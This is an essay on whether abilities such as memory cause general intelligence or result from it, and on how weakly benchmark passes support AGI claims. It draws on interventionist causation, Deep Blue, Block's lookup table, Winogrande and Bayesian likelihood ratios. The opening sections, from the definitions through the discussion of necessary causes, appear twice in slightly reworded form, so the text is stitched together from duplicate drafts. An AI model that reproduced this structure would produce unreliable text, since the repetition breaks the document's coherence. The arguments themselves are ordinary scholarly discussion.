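# Causes and Results of General Intelligence, and What Benchmarks Can Say About AGI

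## What it means for a capability to cause general intelligence or to result from it

General intelligence is the capacity to do well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Humans are the standard example, and a machine that had it would usually be called artificial general intelligence (AGI). People who argue about whether AGI exists, or how far off it is, often list what AI systems can do, but these lists mix very different kinds of capability. For example, a list might include both forming lasting memories and passing a bar exam, the test that licenses lawyers. People use memory to learn almost everything, but they don't use a bar exam pass to learn cooking or Portuguese. Passing the exam is one of many things that someone can learn to do with a good memory, an ability to reason and a few years to spare. It therefore seems that memory helps to produce general intelligence,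 and that general intelligence produces the exam pass. The question is what exactly this difference is, and whether test scores can reveal it.

A machine can have broad knowledge without being able to store new information, which a person could hardly do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-5 got 9 for general knowledge, 10 for reading and writing, and 0 for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to retain new information from recent experience. No law student could have that profile, because a student who stored nothing would never have acquired the knowledge.

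### Capabilities, faculties, skills and AGI

A capability is anything a system can reliably do, from repeating a phone number to drafting a contract. A skill is competence at a particular task or kind of task, and a system may have acquired it in several ways. A faculty is a capability that many tasks draw on and that someone has proposed as a cause of general intelligence. Learning, memory and reasoning are the usual candidates. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines learning as the ability to acquire new knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction, and memory as the ability to store and retrieve information over time. Both definitions describe what a system accomplishes rather than the brain region or software module that accomplishes it, so two systems may have the same faculty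 by quite different means.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most evidence about AGI comes from benchmarks, but researchers don't agree on what level of performance would show AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard. Burnell and colleagues would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in a definition listed in a table in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), require an AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. All three standards describe an AI system with general intelligence at about the human level or above.

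*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) grades systems on two scales instead of setting a single threshold. The scales are performance (how well a system does a given task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a set level). The paper deliberately leaves out how a system gets its results. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), this choice was practical, because researchers had little insight into the mechanisms of many AI systems and a later definition might include them. This is a sensible way to build a measuring scale, but it leaves open what causes general intelligence.

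### Cause, part and result

The claim that memory matters for AGI can mean two things, which people often confuse. It can mean that memory is a cause of general intelligence, because a better memory would make a system better at many other things. It can also mean that memory is part of general intelligence by definition, so that a system without it falls short. The scoring scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues illustrates the difference. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100. If engineers had given it perfect long-term storage and nothing else about it had changed, its total would have risen to 67 by addition alone. The causal claim, which this addition can't test, is that the other nine scores would also have risen, or that the system would have improved at tasks outside the list, for example because it could apply yesterday's corrections to today's work.

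A capability results from general intelligence if general intelligence allowed the system to acquire it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes general intelligence as a "meta-capability", one that enhances the ability to acquire others, and counts scientific understanding, art and philosophy among its products. The ability to pass the bar exam is also a result. A lawyer who forgets the law of trusts loses a skill but does not become less generally intelligent.

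Some definitions of AGI describe its results, some its parts and some its causes, which explains much of the confusion in arguments about it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) sorts the definitions into four families. The first requires that a system can perform any intellectual task a person can, which is mostly a matter of results. The second lists capabilities such as planning, memory and perception, which are parts. The third and fourth are about causes. The third requires that the system can learn any task a person can learn, which is close to the AI researcher François Chollet's proposal to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The fourth defines AGI by a single underlying mechanism, such as a self-improving learner, from which everything else would follow. Kriuk finds none of the four satisfactory alone, and objects to the first because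 a very large collection of narrow capabilities can come close to meeting the definition without having whatever it was meant to capture.

### What "cause" means

We can test whether a capability causes general intelligence or results from it only if "cause" has a meaning that experiments can bear on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes one such meaning, the interventionist account. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X, without affecting Y in any other way, would change Y.

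A barometer's reading and the arrival of a storm both depend on atmospheric pressure, so anyone who observes a low reading has reason to expect a storm: P(storm | low reading) ≠ P(storm). But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make a storm any more likely, so P(storm | do(low reading)) = P(storm). The "do" is computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for a value that somebody has set rather than observed. When somebody sets the needle, the reading no longer depends on the pressure, so it no longer correlates with storms.

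Now put memory in the place of the barometer and breadth of competence in the place of the storm. Memory causes general intelligence, in this sense, if changing a system's memory while holding the rest of the system fixed would change how well it does across a wide range of tasks. The philosophers Woodward and Hitchcock, whose version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, state four conditions on such a change. Applied to memory, they come out like this:

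- The intervention alone must determine how good the memory is.
- It must not affect breadth by some other route. Retraining a model on more text to improve its memory would fail, because the text would also teach it facts.
- It must not itself stem from something that affects breadth anyway. If a company adds memory only to its largest models, the models with memory will do better even if the memory contributes nothing.
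- The other causes of breadth must stay as they were: the same reasoning, the same knowledge, the same tools.

The measure of breadth also has to exclude the memory tests. Otherwise, a change in memory changes measured breadth by definition, and the experimenter mistakes a part of breadth for a cause of it.

The size of the effect is how broadly competent the system would be with the better memory minus how broadly competent it would be with the worse one, in the same background circumstances. When causes interact, a change that has a large effect in one system may have none in another. For example, a better memory is probably of little use to a system that cannot reason about what it has stored. The claim that memory is a cause of general intelligence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of system.

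The same account applies to the bar exam. If engineers load a model with the answers to past exams, its score rises but its other abilities do not, so raising the score this way does not cause breadth. To show that passing results from general intelligence, they would have to weaken the model's ability to learn or reason, give it the same law books, and see whether it still passes.

### Necessary, sufficient and helpful

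A cause in the interventionist sense only has to make a difference in some circumstances, so it may be dispensable. Writers on AGI often want something stronger. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) proposes a test for necessity: a property is a requirement only if a system without it could not acquire and use competences across some non-trivial class of domains. Bakshi concedes that human intelligence is the only instance available for study and relies on the test to separate what any general intelligence would need from what people merely happen to have, which I doubt it can do.

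## What it means for a capability to cause general intelligence or to result from it

General intelligence is the capacity to do well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Humans are the standard example, and a machine with this capacity is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Arguments about whether AGI exists, or how far off it is, often cite lists of what AI systems can do, and these lists mix very different kinds of capability. For example, a list might include both forming lasting memories and passing a bar exam, the test that licenses lawyers. People use memory to learn almost everything, whereas they don't use a bar exam pass to learn cooking or Portuguese. Passing the exam is one of many things that someone with a good memory, an ability to reason and a few years of study can come to do. It therefore seems that memory helps produce general intelligence,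 and that passing the exam results from it. The question is what this difference consists in and whether test scores can reveal it.

A machine can have a capability that results from general intelligence while lacking one that causes it, which is hardly possible in a person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-5, an OpenAI model of that year, on ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-5 got 9 for general knowledge, 10 for reading and writing, and 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. No law student could have that profile, because a student who stored nothing would never have acquired the knowledge.

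### Capabilities, faculties, skills and AGI

A capability is anything a system can reliably do, from repeating a phone number to drafting a contract. A skill is competence at a particular task or kind of task, however the system acquired it. A faculty is a capability that many tasks draw on and that someone has proposed as a cause of general intelligence. Learning, memory and reasoning are the usual candidates. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines learning as the ability to acquire new knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction, and memory as the ability to store and retrieve information over time. Both definitions describe what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so. Two systems may therefore have the same faculty by quite different means, and a faculty in this sense is not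 a region of the brain or a module of software.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Much of the evidence about AGI comes from benchmarks. Researchers disagree about the level a system would have to reach to count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues set the standard at a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Suleyman and Bhaskar, whose definition appears in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), require an AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. All three definitions describe an AI system with general intelligence at about the human level or above.

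*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) grades systems on two scales instead of setting a single threshold. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a set level. The paper deliberately leaves out how a system gets its results. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Morris and colleagues made this choice because researchers had little insight into the mechanisms of many AI systems, and a later definition might include them. Leaving out mechanisms is sensible for a measuring scale, but it leaves open what causes general intelligence.

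### Cause, part and result

Someone who says that memory matters for AGI may mean that it is a cause of general intelligence, so that a better memory would make a system better at many other things. They may instead mean that memory is part of general intelligence, so that a system without it falls short by definition. The scoring scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues shows the difference. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 in total. If engineers had given it perfect long-term storage and nothing else about it had changed, the total would have risen to 67 by addition alone. The causal claim is that the other nine scores would have risen too, or that the system would have improved at tasks outside the list, for example because it could apply yesterday's corrections to today's work. Adding up the scores can't show whether that would happen.

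A capability is a result of general intelligence if general intelligence enabled the system to acquire it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes general intelligence as a "meta-capability" that enhances the ability to acquire other capabilities, and counts scientific understanding, art and philosophy among its products. The ability to pass the bar exam is also a result, since a lawyer who forgets the law of trusts loses a skill but does not become less generally intelligent.

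Definitions of AGI differ in which of these relations they use, and people often talk past one another as a result. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) sorts the definitions into four families. One asks whether a system can perform any intellectual task that a person can, which is mostly a question about results. Another lists capabilities such as planning, memory and perception, which are parts of general intelligence. A third asks whether a system can learn any task a person can learn. This emphasizes a cause, as does the AI researcher François Chollet's proposal to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The last family also emphasizes a cause, since it looks for a single underlying mechanism that would produce everything else. Kriuk finds no family satisfactory alone. The objection to defining AGI by the tasks a system can perform is that a very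 large collection of narrow capabilities can come close to meeting the definition and still lack what it was meant to capture.

### What "cause" means

To test whether a capability causes general intelligence or results from it, we need to define "cause" in terms of something an experiment could show. The interventionist account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out at length, does this. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X, without affecting Y in any other way, would change Y.

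A barometer is the stock example of correlation without causation. Its reading and the arrival of a storm both depend on atmospheric pressure, so a low reading is evidence of a coming storm: P(storm | low reading) ≠ P(storm). Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the chance of a storm: P(storm | do(low reading)) = P(storm). The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a value rather than observing it. Setting the needle removes the correlation because the reading no longer depends on the pressure.

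Now put memory in the place of the barometer and breadth of competence in the place of the storm. Memory causes general intelligence, in this sense, if changing a system's memory while holding the rest of the system fixed would change how well it does across a wide range of tasks. The philosophers Woodward and Hitchcock, whose version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives, put four conditions on such a change. Applied to memory, they come out like this:

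- The intervention alone must determine how good the memory is.
- It must not affect breadth by some other route. Retraining a model on more text to improve its memory would fail, because the text would also teach it facts.
- It must not itself stem from something that affects breadth anyway. If a company adds memory only to its largest models, the models with memory will do better even if the memory contributes nothing.
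- The other causes of breadth must stay as they were: the same reasoning, the same knowledge, the same tools.

The measure of breadth must also exclude memory tests. Otherwise a change in memory changes the measure by definition, and the experimenter mistakes a part of breadth for a cause of it.

The size of the effect is how much more broadly competent the system would be with the better memory than with the worse one, in the same background circumstances. When causes interact, a change that has a large effect in one system may have none in another. For example, a better memory is probably of little use to a system that cannot reason about what it has stored. The claim that memory is a cause of general intelligence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of system.

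The same account applies to the bar exam. Suppose engineers load a model with the answers to past papers. If only its exam score rises, then raising the score in this way does not cause breadth. To show that passing is a result of general intelligence, the engineers would have to weaken the model's ability to learn or reason, give it the same law books, and see whether it still passes.

### Necessary, sufficient and helpful causes

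A cause in the interventionist sense only has to make a difference in some circumstances, so it may not be necessary. Writers on AGI often want to identify requirements, which is a stronger claim. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) counts a property as a requirement only if a system without it could not acquire and use competences across some non-trivial class of domains. Bakshi concedes that human intelligence is the only instance available for study, and uses this test to separate what any general intelligence would need from what people merely happen to have. But applying the test requires knowing what a system without the property could do, and with only one example, that has to be settled by argument. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, would widen the sample a little, since they think apes presumably have general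 intelligence too.

Memory alone is not sufficient for general intelligence, since a hard disk stores information more faithfully than any person and is not intelligent. A set of faculties might be sufficient. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that their ten faculties together capture the key capabilities that a highly general and capable system needs. They also expect that a system with a serious weakness in any one of the ten would be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do, which is closer to a claim that each faculty is necessary.

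Some tasks require processing speed. A self-driving car that identifies a hazard too late, for example, has failed. When time isn't limited, speed seems to be a cause that only helps, since a slow system might manage most of what a fast one can. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of their ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and they recommend measuring it separately.

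### Generality as a collection of capabilities

All this assumes that there is something for the faculties to cause. The essay *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* raises the possibility that there is not. It proposes a subtraction test, which involves listing everything that AI companies want from AGI, such as mathematical reasoning, long projects and automated research, and imagining having all of it in separate, narrow systems. If nothing of value is missing, "generality" may just be a short name for the list. Adding adaptability or transfer (improvement on tasks that nobody trained the system on, caused by training on others) does not obviously help, because each can go on the list as another capability.

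*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) states a related view mathematically. Let f(t) be a model's score on task t, between 0 and 1. The model's generality is the expected value of f(t) for a task t drawn at random from some distribution of tasks. The view that the paper calls realism adds a latent variable, which researchers infer from several measurements and never observe directly. This variable is the model's intelligence, I, and the model's score on each task is a function of I. The paper argues that evaluation needs the average score but not I, and concludes that intelligence is not what enables generality.

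If generality is only an average of capabilities, much of the distinction between causes and results disappears. Each capability is a part of the average, and none is a result of general intelligence, because an average does not produce the numbers that go into it. But capabilities can still affect one another. Raising a model's score on contract law may leave its other scores unchanged, while improving its ability to learn may raise hundreds of them. Someone who thinks of generality as a collection can accept this without positing a separate thing called intelligence, by treating learning as one item in the collection that also causes many of the others.

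The argument against a common cause is also weaker than the argument for measuring breadth directly. Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who posits an "athletic intelligence" fails because no single quantity fits the conflicting demands of the three games. The engineer who optimises across all the games succeeds by learning a representation that "transfers flexibly across all tasks". But a shared representation that improves play in every game is just what a cause of generality would look like. The example shows that one can measure breadth without assuming a common cause, but it leaves open whether there is one.

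*Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* compares two systems that can't be ranked just by counting their capabilities. System A has 1,000 capabilities and no transfer between them. System B has 100, but they extend to domains slightly outside the ones it knows. A may well score higher on any list of capabilities drawn up today, but which system is worth more depends on whether B can keep using each new domain to reach the next. If B stops after one step, A's breadth may be worth more.

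### Fluid and crystallised ability

Psychologists make a distinction similar to the one between causes and results. They separate fluid ability, which is solving new problems without relying on learned methods, from crystallised ability, which is using knowledge and methods already acquired. Both are part of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes as the dominant framework for the structure of human abilities. The theory has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge above them, and a general factor at the top. The general factor is a single statistical dimension that summarises how scores on different tests rise and fall together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that "general intelligence" in this tradition describes correlations between abilities and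 not simply the number of abilities.

Fluid ability fits roughly among the causes of general intelligence and crystallised ability among the results, although knowledge also makes further learning easier. *Disentangling competence and intelligence* makes a similar distinction. It treats intelligence as the way an agent gets understanding it does not already have, which bears only indirectly on how competent the agent is now. Fluid and crystallised ability can also change separately. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, from 2023, 8 points for general knowledge and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning, their nearest equivalent of fluid ability. They gave GPT-5, from two years later, 9 and 7. Both models scored 0 for memory storage.

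How a language model gets its abilities helps explain these uneven profiles. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Tsvi about how near AGI is, Abram describes the main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, most of it written by people, and so picks up facts, styles and methods. Developers then train it on human judgements of better and worse answers. Next comes reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check. The model tries long chains of reasoning, and developers train it towards the ones that work. In use, the model also has a harness, the software that supplies its inputs, tools and memory. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that testing the whole system makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, rather as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The model's weights, its internal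 numbers, usually stay fixed during use, so whatever it seems to learn then is held in its input text or in files that the harness keeps.

### Why the distinction matters for claims about AGI

A model may pass a bar exam because it can learn and reason, because its training covered a lot of law, or both. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that the case for AGI soon relies on making up for slow learning with ever more data and computing power, and that this does not work. In the debate with Abram, Tsvi likewise holds that the performance of current systems is not very strong evidence that they have the makings of a strong mind. Abram accepts that the models of the time learned inefficiently, but suspects that larger models and better training would fix this.

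The two explanations for why a system passed an exam lead to different predictions about how it will handle new material. Suppose a legislature replaces its commercial code. A system that has the causes of general intelligence can read the new code, work out what follows from it and pass next year's exam, and it should be able to do something similar in fields nobody thought to test. A system that has only the results knows the old code very well. It may pass the new exam, but only after its developers train it on the new law, and they will have to do the same for the next subject.

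## Why a skill does not show what produced it

When a machine passes an exam that people can pass only by learning and reasoning, many observers conclude that the machine can learn and reason too. Their argument is that people need general intelligence to do X, the machine does X, and therefore the machine has general intelligence.

The argument draws a conclusion about a machine from a premise about people. The conclusion would follow if the premise were that anything that does X needs general intelligence. But observing people can't establish that, because all people have roughly the same kind of brain and similar limits on memory, speed and study time. In the version that Dhar and colleagues quote, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, defined the aim of AI as building machines that can do what a person would need intelligence to do. Whether a machine needs intelligence to do the same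 things is a separate question, which this definition makes easy to overlook. Chess was the first famous case in which a machine turned out not to need it.

### What a chess machine was supposed to prove

In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*. He was then writing a chess program with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, and in 1958 the three wrote that anyone who built a good chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Hackett, in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, traces this expectation to their belief that the task determines how complex a player's responses must be, whatever the player is made of. If that were right, a machine that played like a grandmaster would have to do something about as complex as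 what a grandmaster does.

Chess programs succeeded with a simpler method. From the current position, the program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It gives each final position a score based on factors such as material and king safety. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side picks the best move for itself, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score.

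A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means examining 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. Alpha–beta pruning, which several people invented, including Newell and Simon, greatly reduces this number. Suppose the program has already found a move that keeps the game level. If it then finds that a second move loses a rook to one particular reply, it can reject the second move without examining the other replies. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it gets the same answer from fewer than 100,000 positions. John McCarthy, who invented the method independently, later remarked that chess programs rely on this limited branching of the move tree. The method suits games with fixed rules, a fully visible board and a modest choice of moves, but it is no use for tasks such as drafting a contract.

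IBM's Deep Blue applied this approach with purpose-built chips that examined more than 100 million positions a second. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist McDermott admitted telling students only a year earlier that computers would not challenge the best players for many years. McDermott also wrote that many people were now rushing to explain that Deep Blue was not really intelligent and that its victory had no bearing on the future of AI. Kasparov later wrote in The New York Review of Books that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. In *AI as Sport* (1997), McCarthy called the match a major sporting event and the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort.

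The match alone could not show that Deep Blue was unintelligent, because a machine that really thought about chess might have played the same moves. People judged it unintelligent because they knew how the program worked and because it could do nothing but play chess. The second reason is better, since a machine could work very differently from a brain and still have general intelligence.

Hackett reports François Chollet's explanation of what went wrong, which is that people play chess using perception, memory, learning and analysis because evolution did not prepare them for the game. A developer who knows in advance that the target is chess can skip all that, for example by representing the board as an array of numbers so that the machine doesn't need to see. The general intelligence of IBM's engineers helped to produce Deep Blue's play, so a skill can result from general intelligence even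 if the system that has the skill is not generally intelligent.

### Affirming the consequent

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) argues that the usual reading of benchmark results commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Even if any system with general intelligence would answer the questions correctly, a system that answers them correctly may not have general intelligence, because something else may have produced the answers. Roitblat's analogy is that you can't tell from an empty cookie jar who took the cookies.

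One of Roitblat's examples is Winogrande, a benchmark of ambiguous pronouns that its designers meant as a test of common sense. In a sentence of this type, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the system has to work out who "they" refers to. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" changes the answer from the councilmen to the demonstrators. A person gets this right by thinking about what councils and demonstrators want, but a system might get it right because "feared" tends to appear near "councilmen" in text and "advocated" near "demonstrators". Roitblat counts ten models that score above 85% on Winogrande, but nobody can tell from the scores which method any of them uses, and Roitblat doesn't show that any of them used the shortcut. A researcher could find out more by testing models on sentences in which the word associations point to the wrong answer.

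Another example shows why the method matters even when the answer is right. A checkerboard can be covered exactly by 32 dominoes, each the size of two squares. If two diagonally opposite corners, which always have the same colour, are cut off, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? One program could try every arrangement and find that none works. Another could use the fact that each domino covers one red square and one black one, while the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both programs correctly answer no. On a much larger board, the first program needs a far longer search, while the second still answers at once. The two programs would get the same score on a test that used only the standard-sized board.

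Roitblat is right about the logic, but draws too strong a conclusion from it. A doctor who sees a characteristic rash and diagnoses measles also reasons from an effect to a cause. The rash doesn't guarantee measles, but the diagnosis is reasonable because few other conditions produce that rash. Roitblat writes that benchmarks are "of no value" for inferring the cause of a correct answer, but this would be true only if systems with and without general intelligence were equally likely to pass. How likely each is to pass depends on the test and on how the system was made.

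### Block's stored conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, whom Roitblat cites, imagined a machine that could hold an intelligent conversation without having any intelligence of its own. Its programmers list every sensible remark a judge could open with and write a sensible reply to each. For each exchange, they list everything the judge might sensibly type next and write replies to that, until they have covered every conversation of, say, an hour. During the test, the machine looks up the conversation so far in the resulting table and prints the stored reply. A judge who could only type questions and read answers would take it for a person, though the only intelligence in its answers would be that of its programmers.

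Nobody could build the table, because even if the judge had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, ten turns would require about 10³⁰ stored replies. The example still shows that intelligent conversation doesn't logically guarantee an intelligent speaker, but it doesn't make a stored table a plausible explanation of any actual conversation. A machine that converses well on any subject, and whose memory is far too small for the table, must be working out at least some of what it says.

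Still, real machines can store a great deal and work out little. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who debated the arrival of AGI with Abram, gives search engines as an example. Before they existed, a computer couldn't write a poem. Afterwards, a few keystrokes could bring up a poem as good as anything by Billy Collins, a former US poet laureate. But a person wrote that poem, so the computer hadn't become any better at writing poetry.

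### Performance copied from people

A language model doesn't usually retrieve whole texts as a search engine does, so its copying is harder to recognise. One participant in an online discussion of AGI sketched a simple model of this copying, which they called a cartoon. It separates general intelligence from performance, meaning what a system can already do well.

In people, general intelligence produces performance. People are born with general intelligence, use it intensively as children and gradually build up skills, although they also copy many skills from others. By the time someone has mastered a field, such as topology or running a shop floor, they rely mostly on existing skills and only occasionally on the general intelligence that helped to produce them. But performance can also come from other sources, such as search in a chess program.

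According to the sketch, a language model gets most of its performance from text that records human performance, which human general intelligence produced. Other sources contribute less. The model may pick up statistical patterns in human writing that no person knows about, and it gains further skills from reinforcement learning and from reasoning at the time of use. Training may also have given the model fragments of general intelligence, but the sketch doesn't specify how much is missing.

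A system can be broadly competent without being generally intelligent. Deep Blue was obviously not a general intelligence, because it could only play chess. A language model can write about law, chemistry and cooking, so we can't rule it out for the same reason. But its skills might be broad only because it learned from a very large record of human skills, which are themselves broad. If so, breadth is much weaker evidence of general intelligence in a language model than in a person.

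In the debate with Abram, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen drew a related distinction between originating an idea and copying it. Someone who independently reinvents a known idea still originates it. According to Benson-Tilsen, children mostly form the concept of a chair for themselves and then learn the word for it, while language models don't acquire their concepts this way. Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) defines AGI as a system that would have very large effects on the world in the same way humanity has, by figuring out how to figure things out and then figuring out a great many things. A list of tasks that a system can do would not establish that it gained its abilities this way.

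Another participant in the discussion endorsed the sketch but thought it gave too small a role to reinforcement learning and too large a role to copying. This matters partly because, on Abram's account, a model that only learns to predict human text can be at best about as good as the text people can produce in quantity. Training on human judgements raises the limit, because people can recognise a better answer than they could have written. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raises it further, because a program grades the answers and human judgement no longer sets the limit. Abram also cites an experiment in which Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained language models on the inputs and outputs of a Python function without showing them its code. The models could sometimes write the code afterwards, so they had inferred something that was not in the training data.

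If reinforcement learning supplies most of the ability, copying explains less of what models can do. But general intelligence isn't the only other explanation, since Deep Blue didn't get its strength by copying grandmasters either. Reinforcement learning might produce many special methods that work wherever a program can check the answer and fail elsewhere. The sketch predicts something similar, with abilities spread less broadly than human ones. Abram expects training on checkable tasks to improve reasoning more generally, and notes that the resulting models got better at many other tasks. The disagreement is about how far the gains extend beyond the training tasks, which researchers can measure.

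People also tend to assume that anything with a skill they recognise has the rest of a human mind. If you give a person a calculator or a web browser, you have a fair idea of what they will then be able to do. Giving the same tool to a language model may have quite different effects, because the model may lack the abilities that a person would combine with it. *An Anthropomorphic AI Dilemma* argues more generally that people will find an AI hard to understand if it does not share whatever generates human abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" of this kind, with superhuman results in some areas alongside errors that few people would make.

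Vocabulary is one skill that means different things in people and in machines. Roitblat points out that a child's vocabulary is somewhat related to the child's general intelligence, which is why intelligence tests have measured it. Developers set a language model's vocabulary when they build the model, so the size of that vocabulary indicates nothing about the model's intelligence.

### How much one pass is worth

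Since a pass is evidence without being proof, the useful question is how much it should change anyone's mind. Bayes' rule answers this. Let G be the claim that a system has general intelligence, and E the fact that it passed some test. Then:

P(G | E) / P(not G | E) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | not G)]

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the test. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a pass would be with and without general intelligence. Multiplying them gives the odds after the test.

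Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has general intelligence, so the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The system then passes a bar exam. Suppose a generally intelligent system would pass with probability 0.9, and a system without general intelligence but with a lot of law in its training data would pass with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and the probability rises from 20% to 27%.

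Now suppose that a system without general intelligence would pass the test only 5% of the time, perhaps because the test concerns a legal code invented for it. The ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18, the new odds are 4.5, and the probability rises to 82%. In both cases the system passed, and a generally intelligent system had a 90% chance of passing. The results differ because the chance of passing without general intelligence differs, and the system's score doesn't show that chance.

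Newell, Shaw and Simon in effect assumed that this chance was close to zero for chess. If it had been, their reasoning would have been sound. But they lacked a good alternative explanation of strong play, which engineers supplied over the next forty years.

These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about them. Roitblat considers it an extraordinary claim that current models have general intelligence, because developers train them to fill in missing words. Someone who starts at 2% for that reason reaches only 27% after the harder test. The 0.9 is also open to question. *General Intelligence* argues that a mind designed very differently from ours could work on a very wide variety of problems without performing at a human level. A machine might then be generally intelligent and still fail the bar exam. If such machines are common, passing is weaker evidence for general intelligence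 than the example assumes, and failing is weaker evidence against it.

### Ten benchmarks with one alternative explanation

AI companies usually announce a new model with results from many benchmarks. We can multiply the likelihood ratios of these results only if, once we know whether the system has general intelligence, passing one test doesn't make passing another more likely. Under that condition, ten passes with a ratio of 1.5 each would give a combined ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raise the probability of general intelligence from 20% to 94%. Benchmarks often violate the condition because a single alternative explanation can account for passes on many of them.

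To see how much difference this makes, suppose that a system without general intelligence has a 60% chance of having been trained on the kind of material that all ten benchmarks use. If it was, it passes each one with probability 0.9, as a generally intelligent system would. If it wasn't, it passes each with probability 0.15. The chance of passing any one benchmark without general intelligence is then:

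0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6

This is the same figure as before, so a single pass still raises the probability from 20% to 27%. With general intelligence, the chance of passing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Without it, the chance is about 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21, because a system that lacked the right training would almost never pass all ten. The ratio for the whole set is 0.35/0.21, or about 1.7, so passing all ten raises the probability from 20% to 29%.

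So ten passes are hardly stronger evidence of general intelligence than one. The second benchmark raises its probability from 27% to 29%, and the other eight together add less than half a percentage point. After two passes, it's clear that the system has either general intelligence or the right training. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish between these, because both lead to the same pass rate. One pass on the harder test from the earlier example, which the training would not help with, would raise the probability from 29% to 88%.

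High scores on real benchmarks share several possible explanations other than general intelligence. Roitblat notes that once a benchmark is public, its questions are likely to end up in the training data of later models, which may memorise the answers. Benson-Tilsen adds that developers train models specifically on short tasks with clear, measurable results. These are also the tasks where people can most easily see that a machine has done well, and they make convenient benchmarks. A model might therefore do well on nearly every published test and much worse on long, unusual projects where success is hard to measure.

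A hundred benchmarks of the same kind would still leave the probability at 29%. But benchmarks that differ in the right ways can add a good deal of evidence. If one tests law, another the repair of unfamiliar machinery, and a third a game invented last week, no single body of training material is likely to cover all three.

### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

The main reply is that we also judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do. We conclude that a colleague is intelligent without examining their brain, so it seems unfair to demand more from a machine.

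The comparison leaves out how much we already know about people. Roitblat observes that psychologists who give someone an intelligence test assume the person has human intelligence and measure how much. With a machine, the question is whether it has any. In Bayesian terms, we start out nearly certain that another adult has general intelligence, so one more good conversation barely changes our belief.

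A high exam score also rules out more alternative explanations when a person gets it than when a language model does. A law student can't memorise every past exam paper and every textbook. Practice does raise people's scores, and Roitblat cites a figure from the College Board, which runs the SAT, that 20 hours of practice for this college admissions test raises a student's score by 115 points. But a language model has access to far more practice material than a student could memorise in that time.

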